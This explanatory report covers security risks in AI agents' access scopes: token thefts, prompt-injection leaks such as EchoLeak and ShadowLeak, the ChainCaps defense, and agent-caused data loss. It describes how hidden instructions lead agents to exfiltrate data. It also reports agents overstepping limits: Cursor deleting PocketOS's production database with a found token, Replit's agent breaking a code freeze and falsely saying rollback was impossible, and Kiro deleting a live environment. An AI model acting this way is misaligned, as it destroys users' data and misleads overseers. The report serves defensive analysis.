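A Google analyst said that over 700 organisations were "potentially impacted", while Salesforce said that a "small number of customers" were (CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). Both statements could be true, because the intruder may not have taken data from every company whose token they held, and even 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers. But Salesforce also had a reason to make the number sound small.

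The best-supported estimate is that the Drift incident affected hundreds of organizations. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) both use that figure. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, lost mostly business contact details, internal sales records and basic support data.

The loss also varied with what each company had connected. The software company Elastic found that the thefts had not affected its Salesforce tenant but had exposed one email account through a separate connection called Drift Email.

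### How the access ended

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Google told CyberScoop that the attacks stopped at that point. Salesloft initially said, incorrectly, that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also used Drift Email tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised companies to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

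Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected a service with an API key had to revoke the key themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September.

Cloudflare learned of the problem only on 23 August, six days after the intruder copied its support cases. It then had to find and replace each exposed credential.

### The same weakness at Klue

Something similar happened in June 2026 at Klue, which supplies sales teams with information about competitors. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, an intruder used a compromised GitHub token on 11 June to add code to the service that connects Klue to customers' other software. The code collected OAuth tokens, including refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce warned Klue of suspicious activity the next day, and Klue replaced its OAuth credentials that morning.

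The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports that the thieves used scripts to copy contact details, support cases and business reports in bulk from Klue customers' Salesforce accounts. They then tried to extort money from those customers. More than a dozen organisations, including the password manager company LastPass, confirmed that the breach had affected them. Klue's product also connected to Google Drive, Slack and SharePoint, so a customer's exposure depended on more than its Salesforce settings.

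The two accounts disagree on some details. FINRA says Klue detected the breach, while Klue says Salesforce raised the alarm. FINRA also says the intruder got in with a service account's credential, while Klue says the intruder used a GitHub token. Klue's account is probably more reliable on both points, since it draws on CrowdStrike's completed investigation and gives Klue less credit for the discovery.

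Klue cut off access within about a day, far sooner than Salesloft did, but its customers still lost data. When an export takes only a few minutes, limiting what a token can read may help more than revoking it quickly.

### Three conditions for a leak

Nobody has to steal a token if they can persuade the agent to send the data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together make this possible:

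- *Private data:* the agent can read information that outsiders shouldn't see.
- *Untrusted content:* text written by an attacker can reach the model.
- *A way to send data out:* the agent can communicate with the outside world.

Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. An attacker can therefore put instructions in that material that tell the agent which private data to find and where to send it.

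A mailbox meets the first two conditions at once, and the third is easy to meet by accident. Even without permission to send email, an agent can leak stolen text by putting it in the address of a web page it visits or an image it loads. According to Willison, a link that the agent gives its user to click also meets the third condition.

Companies can buy filters that try to detect malicious instructions. Willison is sceptical of them because an attacker can keep trying even if a filter catches 95% of attacks. When researchers have reported data leaks, vendors have usually blocked the route by which the data left. That works for a finished product, but no vendor can do it for someone who assembles an agent from several companies' tools.

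### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for mail and documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how Copilot met all three conditions. Copilot could read any mail and files that an employee could open. An outsider could give it instructions by emailing that employee. When she later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents, then write an answer containing a web address with confidential details in it. Her software requested the address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without her clicking anything.

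Copilot couldn't send email by itself. An administrator who checked it for sending permissions would have found nothing wrong, because the data escaped through how the software displayed its answer. A company therefore can't rule out this kind of leak by reading a list of scopes.

Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

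EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, with no known victims. It is good evidence that prompt injection could leak data from a major AI product, but it doesn't show how often attackers succeed. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing a real leak from an AI product in use, which is doubtful because Willison's list of similar flaws goes back to one in ChatGPT in April 2023.

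### Scopes that are safe apart and unsafe together

The three conditions can come from different services. This table shows which conditions some common scopes and tools meet. These are judgements based on what each one allows.

| Scope or tool | Private data? | Untrusted content? | A way to send data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail.Read (Microsoft 365) | Yes | Yes | No |
| drive.readonly (Google) | Yes | If outsiders share files with the user | No |
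| api (Salesforce), read access only | Yes | Yes, if customers write support cases | No |
| Mail.Send (Microsoft 365) | No | No | Yes |
| chat:write (Slack) | No | No | If outsiders are in the channel |
| Web browsing | No | Yes | Yes |

Many pairs of rows meet all three conditions, though no single row does. An agent that can read Salesforce cases and browse the web could follow instructions in a fake support case and send other customers' details to an outside site. Salesforce's consent screen lists only the Salesforce scope, and web browsing usually has no consent screen, so nobody explicitly approves the combination.

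ShadowLeak, another flaw that researchers demonstrated, was a combination of this kind. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* explains that hidden instructions in an email could lead the agent to search the inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The web request came from OpenAI's servers, so the company might have found no trace of it on the user's computer. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There was no known campaign against real users.

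A single connector can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can write, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a later case in which the security company PromptArmor showed that a malicious web page could lead Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect credentials and send them out through a browser.

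A company can check an agent by listing all of the agent's tools, across every service, and seeing whether each of the three columns contains a "yes". If they all do, the company could remove a tool or split the work between two agents. For example, one agent could read mail but have no way to send data out, while another browses the web without access to private data. The separation fails if the first agent can pass its findings to the second.

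Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. This is sound advice against data theft, but it rules out a lot of ordinary office work, since an assistant that answers email meets all three conditions. It also doesn't cover leaks that involve no attacker, such as when an agent emails confidential figures to the wrong people because it misjudged who should see them.

### How ChainCaps follows the data

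*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every step, but the email sends out salary data that should have stayed inside the company. The paper calls this *permission laundering* and proposes controlling where each piece of data can go instead of banning combinations of tools.

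ChainCaps is a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. It gives every piece of data a *budget*, the set of destinations the data may still reach. Suppose a company allows its agent to show salaries to the user but not send them anywhere, and to show or email figures that are already public. If the agent writes a summary from both, ChainCaps allows the summary to reach only the destinations allowed for both sources. The agent can show the summary to the user but not email it.

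In general, when a tool produces an output *y* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the output's budget is

B(y) = P ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where *P* is the largest budget the company allows for that tool's output and ∩ means "the destinations common to both sets". An intersection can remove destinations but never add one. If ChainCaps allows data to go somewhere, every source behind that data must have allowed the destination from the start. A company can permit an exception with a signed token that works only once, for one specific request.

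ChainCaps can't trace which documents in a model's context influenced a particular sentence, so it applies the restrictions on all of them to whatever the model writes next. After the agent in the example read the salary spreadsheet, it couldn't email anyone, even about lunch, until its session was reset.

### Does ChainCaps work?

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 tasks designed to cause a leak or other misuse and 26 harmless ones, with three runs per task. Attacks succeeded in 25.2% to 67.8% of runs without ChainCaps, depending on the model, and in 0% to 4.8% with it. The models still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. The attack rates are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed in ordinary office work, because the researchers chose tasks likely to expose this weakness.

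The delay was typically a negligible 0.13 milliseconds per tool call. ChainCaps also blocked all 14 attempts in a test where attackers adapted to its rules.

Most of the remaining failures involved steps that ChainCaps couldn't detect because it monitors only what goes through the MCP connection. For example, an agent could write restricted data into a script and run the script later, or pass data between commands on the computer itself.

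The results also depend heavily on the *manifests*, the files that describe where each tool's data comes from and where it may go. Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of care in writing them:

| Who wrote the manifests? | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| An expert | 100% | 100% |
| Someone following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Someone without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

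Careless manifests let most attacks through and blocked half of the legitimate work. The checklist recovered most of the benefit, which is encouraging for companies without a specialist. But these percentages would fit a test with as few as 11 attacks, so the exact gap between an expert and a checklist may not mean much.

ChainCaps also wrongly blocked 45% of a set of difficult but harmless tasks when it carried restrictions over from one task to the next, and 20% when it cleared them between tasks. A company might accept those error rates for an agent that handles payroll, but staff who use a general assistant would probably look for a way around the blocks.

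ChainCaps probably wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak if its policy had allowed Copilot to show internal documents to the employee. The leak happened after Copilot showed her its answer, when her software fetched a web address in that answer. A company that uses ChainCaps still needs an application that doesn't load outside content automatically.

### When the agent answers in a shared channel

An agent can also disclose data to colleagues. Suppose Alice, who runs human resources, connects a Slack agent to her Microsoft 365 account with the delegated permission Files.Read.All. In a channel with 40 people, she asks when the Berlin office is moving. The agent finds the date in a confidential document, and its reply includes both the date and a plan to cut 12 jobs there.

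This happened without anyone tricking the agent or stealing a token, because the delegated permission limited which files the agent could read but not who would read its answer.

The risk is greater if other people in the channel can ask questions too. If the agent uses Alice's token to answer them, each colleague can get information from any file she can open. The agent becomes a confused deputy even though its permission is delegated.

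A safer rule is to let the agent use a document only if everyone in the channel can open it. If R(m) is the set of documents that member *m* can open, the agent may use

R(m₁) ∩ R(m₂) ∩ … ∩ R(m₄₀).

ChainCaps applies the same operation to budgets, using data sources instead of readers. The rule could make the agent nearly useless in a large channel, because one guest from a supplier might limit it to public documents. The rule also checks only current members, but someone who joins next month can usually scroll back and read the answer.

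Alternatively, the agent could reply privately to whoever asked, using that person's own permissions. Alice would get her date and the confidential details, and a colleague who asked the same question would get only what he could have found himself. The other people in the channel wouldn't see either answer, so Alice would have to decide what to share with them.

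## What can go wrong when an agent can delete data?

A company can often undo a deletion, unlike a leak. If an agent deletes 5,000 customer records and an administrator restores them from a recycle bin an hour later, the company has been without them for only an hour. But the same scope may also let the agent empty the bin, and if the newest backup is three months old, the company would then lose three months of records.

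### Editing scopes that also delete

Like Files.ReadWrite.All, many editing scopes also allow deletion. Merill, in *MailboxItem.ReadWrite*, describes another Microsoft example, which covers the items in a user's mailbox.

Some editing scopes also cover permanent deletion. In April 2025, Microsoft released API operations that permanently delete messages, contacts, events and whole mail folders (Microsoft, 2025). To delete a message this way, a program needs only Mail.ReadWrite, the permission it would use to mark mail as read. Programs that already had this permission presumably needed no new approval to start permanently deleting mail. Office 365 IT Pros' *How to Permanently Remove Mailbox Items with the Graph API* (2025) points out that the API also has no confirmation step.

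Unlike Mail.ReadWrite, Google's gmail.modify scope does not allow permanent deletion. Google tells developers to request its full mailbox scope only if their application must delete mail immediately and permanently.

### How long does the company have to notice?

Data deleted "permanently" may still be recoverable for a while. According to Microsoft, a permanently deleted message goes to a folder called Purges, which Outlook can't open. Microsoft erases it after a set period unless the mailbox is on hold, meaning its contents must be preserved. This kind of delayed deletion is called a *soft delete*.

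The table compares soft deletes and other ways to recover deleted data at Microsoft and at two companies that host software, Replit and Railway. On Replit, people build applications with an AI agent. Railway's rules come from its *Back Up and Restore Postgres* and *Changelog #0288* (2026). A *volume* is a unit of storage that can hold a whole database.

| What the agent deletes | Can the company get it back? |
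|---|---|
| A message, permanently (Microsoft 365) | Possibly, for a set period |
| A live database (Replit) | Yes, if it contacts support within seven days |
| A volume (Railway) | Yes, for 48 hours |
| The contents of a volume, by wiping it (Railway) | Only from a copy kept elsewhere |
| Records inside a database (Railway) | Only if someone set up backups beforehand |

The last three rows can look like the same accident to the person who lost the data. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked Railway's support forum for help in May after replacing a database volume. According to the reply, the 48-hour period applies if the customer deleted the old volume but not if they wiped it.

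A waiting period helps only if someone notices the deletion before it ends. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour waiting period ends on Sunday. A company will notice immediately if its website stops working, but it might not miss an archive of old contracts for months.

Backups have the same limitation. If the customer turns them on, Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If an agent deletes records and nobody notices for five weeks, the only remaining backups from before the deletion are monthly ones, and the newest could be missing up to 30 days of work.

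Restoring an old backup can also overwrite newer work, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's file experiment. Railway's *point-in-time recovery* avoids this by creating a second database with the data as it was at a chosen moment, so staff can copy only the missing records into the current one. It can go back about four weeks, but not to a time before the customer enabled it.

### Backups the same token can erase

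A backup offers little protection against an agent whose token can delete it. On Railway, wiping a volume also deletes all its backups, so Railway advises customers to export copies to separate storage, either on Railway or with another provider. Another provider is safer, because a broad enough Railway token could probably delete separate storage on Railway too.

### Deletions that spread

Business systems often copy changes to each other, including deletions. Suppose an agent deletes 300 seemingly duplicate contacts from a sales database, and a nightly sync then deletes them from the mailing list and the help desk. Restoring them to the sales database may not restore them to the other two. If the restored contacts get new IDs, old invoices and support tickets may no longer be linked to them.

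In April 2022, a script at the software company Atlassian deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes, with no AI involved (Atlassian, 2022). A team wanted to remove an old app from the sites but supplied the sites' identifiers instead of the app's, and the API accepted either kind without a warning. The script also deleted some customers' contact details, so those customers couldn't file support tickets in the usual way.

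Atlassian had backups, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some waited up to 14 days for their sites to be restored. Each site's data was spread across many services, and Atlassian's first restoration method gave each site new identifiers, so staff had to replace the old ones throughout the data. A company that checks only how recent its backups are could miss the risk of a slow recovery.

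### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database, which Railway hosted. The founder gave a detailed account on X the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

1. The agent, a tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a separate version of the system for testing.
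2. It found that a credential didn't match, and chose to fix this by deleting a Railway volume. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway one deletion request, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume contained the *production* database, the live one that customers used. The database and its backups disappeared in about nine seconds.

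The agent's second step fits agents' tendency to escalate after an error. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The explanation is plausible but weak evidence, because a model can later give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane restored a backup from three months earlier and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The backup also didn't match Stripe, which was still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in PocketOS.

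### Why could a domain token delete a database?

Crane says that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Abdelwahab, responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, but that PocketOS had created an account token, the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious.

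Railway's *Public API* lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one environment within a project. These types limit where a token works, but none restricts it to one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

A narrower Railway token might therefore not have protected the database. If the domains belonged to the live product, PocketOS would have needed a token for the production environment, and that token might also have been able to delete the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

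### When did it happen, and how much did PocketOS lose?

The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane describes a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* gives the same date. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) implies Saturday, but that was the day of Crane's post.

Reports also differ on how much data was lost. Before Railway recovered the data, Crane wrote that three months of reservations were gone. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) refers to "significant data loss". According to Leib, Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim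 of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

PocketOS therefore seems to have lost little or no data permanently. The harm was a weekend of disruption for the company and its customers, plus any work needed to reconcile the recovered data with bookings made or rebuilt in the meantime.

The data was recoverable because Railway keeps its own disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab says that the agent's request had also marked PocketOS's backups for deletion, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard.

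Other customers couldn't count on the same outcome. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume through the same API operation. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

### What Railway changed

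Railway extended the 48-hour period to deletions made through its API and now also delays the deletion of backups. An agent can still take a database offline with one request, but the customer has two days to reverse it.

Railway also promised to make each token's level of access clearer. Its documentation still lists no account, workspace or project token limited to particular operations. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat even a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access.

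Railway would prefer agents to use its own Railway Agent or its MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can misuse any tool it has, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The short-lived tokens do remove one danger, because they leave no credential in a file for another agent to find.

The Railway Agent holds destructive changes until the user approves them. In May 2026, danniel-porto (2026) wrote in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that the agent had erased a live database. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so Railway had never applied them.

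### Replit: a code freeze that froze nothing

The PocketOS agent found a credential that nobody had meant it to use. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database using access that Replit had provided.

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application with Replit's agent. SaaStr reports that he had declared a *code freeze*, a ban on changes, and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles. Replit used the same database for development and the live application, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so the agent's experiments could affect the real records.

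The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the earlier version. The Stack quotes Replit documentation saying that the rollback feature covered database changes. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) says Lemkin recovered the data himself, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post quoting Fast Company, credits Replit.

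In both cases, the first report of a permanent loss was wrong. At Replit, the agent made that report, and Lemkin might have given up if he had believed it. After a deletion, a company should ask the provider what it can recover rather than rely on the agent that deleted the data.

Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

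Today Replit's agent can read the production database but can't modify it directly. However, if the agent removes a table or column from the development database, Replit makes the same change in production when the user next publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection depends on the user reading the warning.

### Was it the model or the platform?

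Crane blames the vendors, mainly for building systems in which one request could destroy everything. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permitted token had caused the deletion. Both have an interest in who is blamed, so a fairer test is which single change would have prevented each loss. The answers are judgements based on the accounts above.

| Change | PocketOS | Replit |
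|---|---|---|
| A model that asks before deleting | Yes | Yes |
| A credential limited to its purpose, such as managing domains | Yes | Unlikely, because building an application can involve deleting data |
| An agent whose own access covers only the test environment | No, because it found another token | Yes |
| A delay before permanent deletion | No, but it would have made recovery quicker | No, and rollback was already available |

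Limiting the credential's permissions is more reliable than depending on the model's caution or on instructions. A more cautious model would have prevented both losses, but PocketOS was already using what Crane calls the best model available, with written safety rules, and Lemkin had repeated his instruction eleven times.

The right limit depends on the agent's job. Replit's agent needed to delete data only in a test database. PocketOS's domain token may have needed access to the live system, but only to change domains. Railway let users restrict where a token worked but not which operations it could perform, so the token couldn't be limited to domain changes.

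PocketOS could have prevented its loss without Railway's help by keeping the token out of the agent's reach. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, criticises PocketOS for storing the token with its code and Railway for making the token so powerful. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. An administrator who reviewed only the permissions given to the agent would have missed the token, because the agent could use any credential it found on the machine.

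## What can go wrong when an agent can change deployments or settings?

PocketOS created its token to manage web domains. That is one of several permissions that let an agent change the software a company runs or the settings that control it. An agent with these permissions can change a whole system for everyone who uses it with one edit, and the edit stays in place after the agent loses access.

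### What do these scopes control?

*Deploying* software means putting a version of it into use, often on a hosting platform such as Vercel. The running code usually needs secrets, such as a database password or an API key. Companies often store these as *environment variables*, named values that the platform passes to the program when it runs. Browsers and mail servers use domain records to find the company's website and email servers. A *webhook* sends data to a chosen web address whenever a certain event happens, such as a code change.

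Security settings belong to the same class. They control how staff prove who they are when signing in, whether outsiders can open documents by default, who has administrator roles, and whether logging is on.

The table gives examples from GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the integration permissions that Vercel publishes, and Microsoft's permissions for Microsoft 365.

| Area | Permission | What a program can change |
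|---|---|---|
| Code | repo (GitHub) | Code in every repository the user can edit, plus webhooks and collaborators |
| Build steps | workflow (GitHub) | The files that control automatic testing and release |
| Webhooks | admin:repo_hook (GitHub) | Where a repository sends data about its activity |
| Releases | Deployment, write (Vercel) | Which versions of the software exist on the platform |
| Secrets | Global Project Environment Variables, write (Vercel) | Every environment variable in the account |
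| Domains | Domain, write (Vercel) | Whether the account keeps a domain name |
| Sign-in rules | Policy.ReadWrite.ConditionalAccess (Microsoft) | The conditions staff must meet to sign in |
| Sharing defaults | SharePointTenantSettings.ReadWrite.All (Microsoft) | Tenant-wide SharePoint settings, including sharing with outsiders |

Some of these permissions allow more than their purpose suggests. A company might give an agent GitHub's repo scope to correct a typo, but the agent could also add a webhook or invite a collaborator. The repo_deployment scope is narrower than it sounds, because it covers only deployment statuses and gives no access to the code.

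According to Vercel, the write permission for all environment variables also includes reading them. A company that grants it so an agent can update one setting therefore also lets the agent see the other readable values. Heroku, another hosting platform, excludes these variables from its write scope, so a program needs the write-protected scope to reach them. This helps less if the program can also change an application's code, because that code receives the secrets when it runs.

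### Why does one change reach so far?

Suppose a company uses Supabase for its application's database and sign-in, and asks an agent to fix a customer's sign-in problem. Supabase's *Scopes for your OAuth App* lists an Auth scope whose write version allows changes to a project's sign-in configuration. The agent uses this scope to stop requiring a second proof of identity. The customer gets in, but now anyone who steals a customer's password can get into that customer's account with it alone.

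An agent that could edit only one customer's account would have weakened sign-in security for only that account. The mistake might also go unnoticed for months, since few customers report that signing in has become easier.

Changes to shared code can spread even further, from one company to thousands. In March 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a component developers use in their build steps, so that it printed secrets into build logs. More than 20,000 repositories used it, according to The Stack's *Secret-printing code, phishing attempts flagged on GitHub*, though the number that lost secrets may be much lower. No AI agent was involved, but a change made by an agent that maintains a popular component can spread just as far.

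Revoking an agent's token prevents further requests but doesn't undo the changes the agent has already made. The application in the example would still accept a password alone, and a webhook would keep forwarding data until someone removed it. Faulty code is often easier to reverse than a changed setting because repositories keep earlier versions. To restore a setting, someone may have to remember the old value or find it in a log.

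### Why can editing a build workflow expose every secret?

GitHub Actions is a service that runs *workflows*, lists of automatic steps for testing and releasing code. GitHub describes such build tools as offering "remote code execution as a service". They run whatever steps the workflow file contains, with the credentials needed to release the company's software.

An agent that can edit a GitHub workflow file can choose which secrets the workflow gets and what it does with them. GitHub doesn't reveal stored secrets through its API, but GitHub's *Secrets* explains that a workflow can read any secret that its file explicitly includes. GitHub's security guidance warns that any user with write access to a repository has read access to all the secrets configured there.

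The exposure can extend beyond that repository. A company can share one secret among several repositories, and a workflow's credentials may grant access to the company's AWS account or permission to publish software. An administrator could easily miss this exposure if the agent's grant lists no permission called "secrets".

Without GitHub's workflow scope, a program can't add or change a workflow file unless an identical file already exists on another branch of the repository. This provides some protection, but workflows usually run scripts and tests stored with the ordinary code. An agent that can edit those may be able to change what runs with access to the secrets without touching the workflow file.

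Attackers have stolen credentials on a large scale by adding workflows to repositories, though the published accounts don't describe AI agents taking part. GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked credentials, found that a campaign in September 2025 took 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories this way. Some of the stolen credentials were for publishing software, which left 24 packages at risk of malicious releases.

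A later campaign, Gheist, used stolen GitHub tokens. Zorz (2026), in *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign*, reports that researchers at the security company Wiz recovered more than 13,500 branches the attackers had planted from over 850 accounts. This count mostly reflects attempts, because GitHub blocks the attack in public repositories, but Wiz saw the workflows run in private ones.

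Since July 2026, GitHub has held workflow runs that look malicious until a collaborator approves them in a signed-in web session (GitHub, 2026). A program with only an API token can't give that approval, so this is a good safeguard against agents as well as people using stolen tokens. It doesn't cover private repositories, where companies keep most of their commercial code, and it depends on GitHub recognising a run as suspicious.

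A more direct remedy is to withhold secrets from modified or unexpected workflows. GitHub (2026) proposed doing this in a March roadmap by tying each secret to particular workflows, branches or environments. GitHub also planned to stop people who have only write access to the code from managing secrets. That change would do little by itself, because an agent can use a secret through a workflow without being able to manage it.

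Companies can store their most important secrets in a protected *environment* on GitHub, such as one for production. A workflow can't use those secrets until a designated reviewer approves. GitHub cautions that this is less reliable on machines the company runs itself, because one job can leave behind changes that affect the next.

### Vercel and Context.ai

An agent product can also put deployment secrets at risk even if it has no deployment scope. In April 2026, Vercel disclosed that an intruder had reached its internal systems through an AI product that an employee used.

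The product was the AI Office Suite from Context AI (also called Context.ai), where users worked with agents on documents, presentations and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) doesn't mention the extent of the grant in its own bulletin. Together, the two companies describe this sequence:

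1. An intruder entered Context AI's AWS environment and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users. Context AI detected the intrusion in March 2026.
2. The intruder used one of the tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace and took over the employee's account there.
3. That account led to the employee's Vercel account, and from there to a Vercel environment.
4. The intruder listed and decrypted environment variables that customers had stored on Vercel.

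The intruder stole a token that the AI product held. Neither company describes an AI agent carrying out any of these steps, so the case resembles the Drift thefts more than the PocketOS deletion. The companies also don't explain how a token for Google Workspace gave the intruder control of the whole account. An administrator who checked only which programs could deploy code would have had no reason to examine a tool for writing documents.

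Vercel says that the intruder decrypted "non-sensitive" variables, a term that makes the exposure sound milder than it was. Vercel's *Sensitive Environment Variables* defines a sensitive variable as one whose value nobody can read after it is created. A non-sensitive variable is one that Vercel can turn back into readable text, and it may contain a database password. Vercel told customers to treat any API keys, tokens, database credentials and signing keys in these variables as potentially exposed. Vercel's current documentation uses the clearer names Secret and Config.

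The bulletin gives no total for the customers affected. Vercel first identified "a limited subset" and later found a small number of additional accounts. It also found a few accounts whose compromise seemed unrelated to the incident.

The intruder could have done more damage by altering software that Vercel publishes for other developers. Vercel checked its packages on npm, a public library of reusable code, with help from GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket. It found no sign of tampering.

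Vercel advised the affected customers to replace their credentials immediately. It warned that deleting a Vercel project or account wouldn't remove the risk, because a stolen database password would still work. It also brought in Google's Mandiant, notified the police, and improved the defaults and safeguards for environment variables. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

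Context AI had already shut down the AWS environment and the consumer product, but only after the intruder had taken the tokens. It initially informed one customer. It learned of the probable token theft in April, partly from information Vercel provided.

Context AI also says that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access. Context AI has an interest in sharing the blame, but the claim is plausible. If Vercel had required an administrator to approve new applications, someone other than the employee would have seen the request.

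### Did Kiro cause the AWS disruption?

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, reportedly caused a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used. AWS engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Reuters summary of a February 2026 Financial Times report.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. In a statement quoted by The Stack, Amazon said the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

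The two accounts are largely compatible. According to The Decoder, Amazon called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", which concedes that they were. The role's permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it did. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done as much damage. Still, most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a problem in it.

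The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that, according to employees, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, which helps explain the failure. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval for the changes, although they normally would have. Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that request goes to the engineer already using it.

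Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which would add the missing approval. This suggests that Amazon's diagnosis was correct but incomplete. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies when an agent requests access.

There is less evidence for a second outage that the Financial Times linked to Amazon's AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", so a smaller internal incident may have occurred.

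### Proposing a change and applying it

Peer review separates the power to propose a change from the power to make it. If Kiro had only been able to propose changes, the engineers would have received a plan to delete the environment and could have rejected it.

On GitHub, an agent can edit code on a *branch*, a separate line of work, and open a *pull request*, a request to merge the edits into the main version. The company can require that automatic tests pass and a person approves before the merge. Blacksmith, which runs GitHub workflows for other companies, says its application delivers every change this way and has no permission to bypass a customer's rules.

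GitHub has no OAuth scope that lets an agent only propose code changes. The repo scope lets an agent write to the code, so the company relies on its rules for the main branch to turn the agent's edits into proposals. Those rules offer little protection if the agent can change them. GitHub advises developers whose application only creates repositories to request the "Repository creation" permission rather than the broader "Administration" permission, because the latter also covers other administrative functions.

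The approval also has to come from someone other than the agent. GitHub warns that letting automation approve pull requests could be a security risk, and companies can block workflows from doing so. They can also require *code owners* to approve edits to particular files, and workflow files are a sensible choice.

An agent's proposed code change can still do harm before anyone accepts it. Build systems often test new code as soon as it arrives, so the agent's code may run before a reviewer has read it. If the tests have access to production secrets, the agent's code does too. Blacksmith says its application requests no access to secrets, but that doesn't rule out indirect access, because one of its features edits workflow files, which can use secrets. A company that wants proposals to be harmless has to test them without production credentials.

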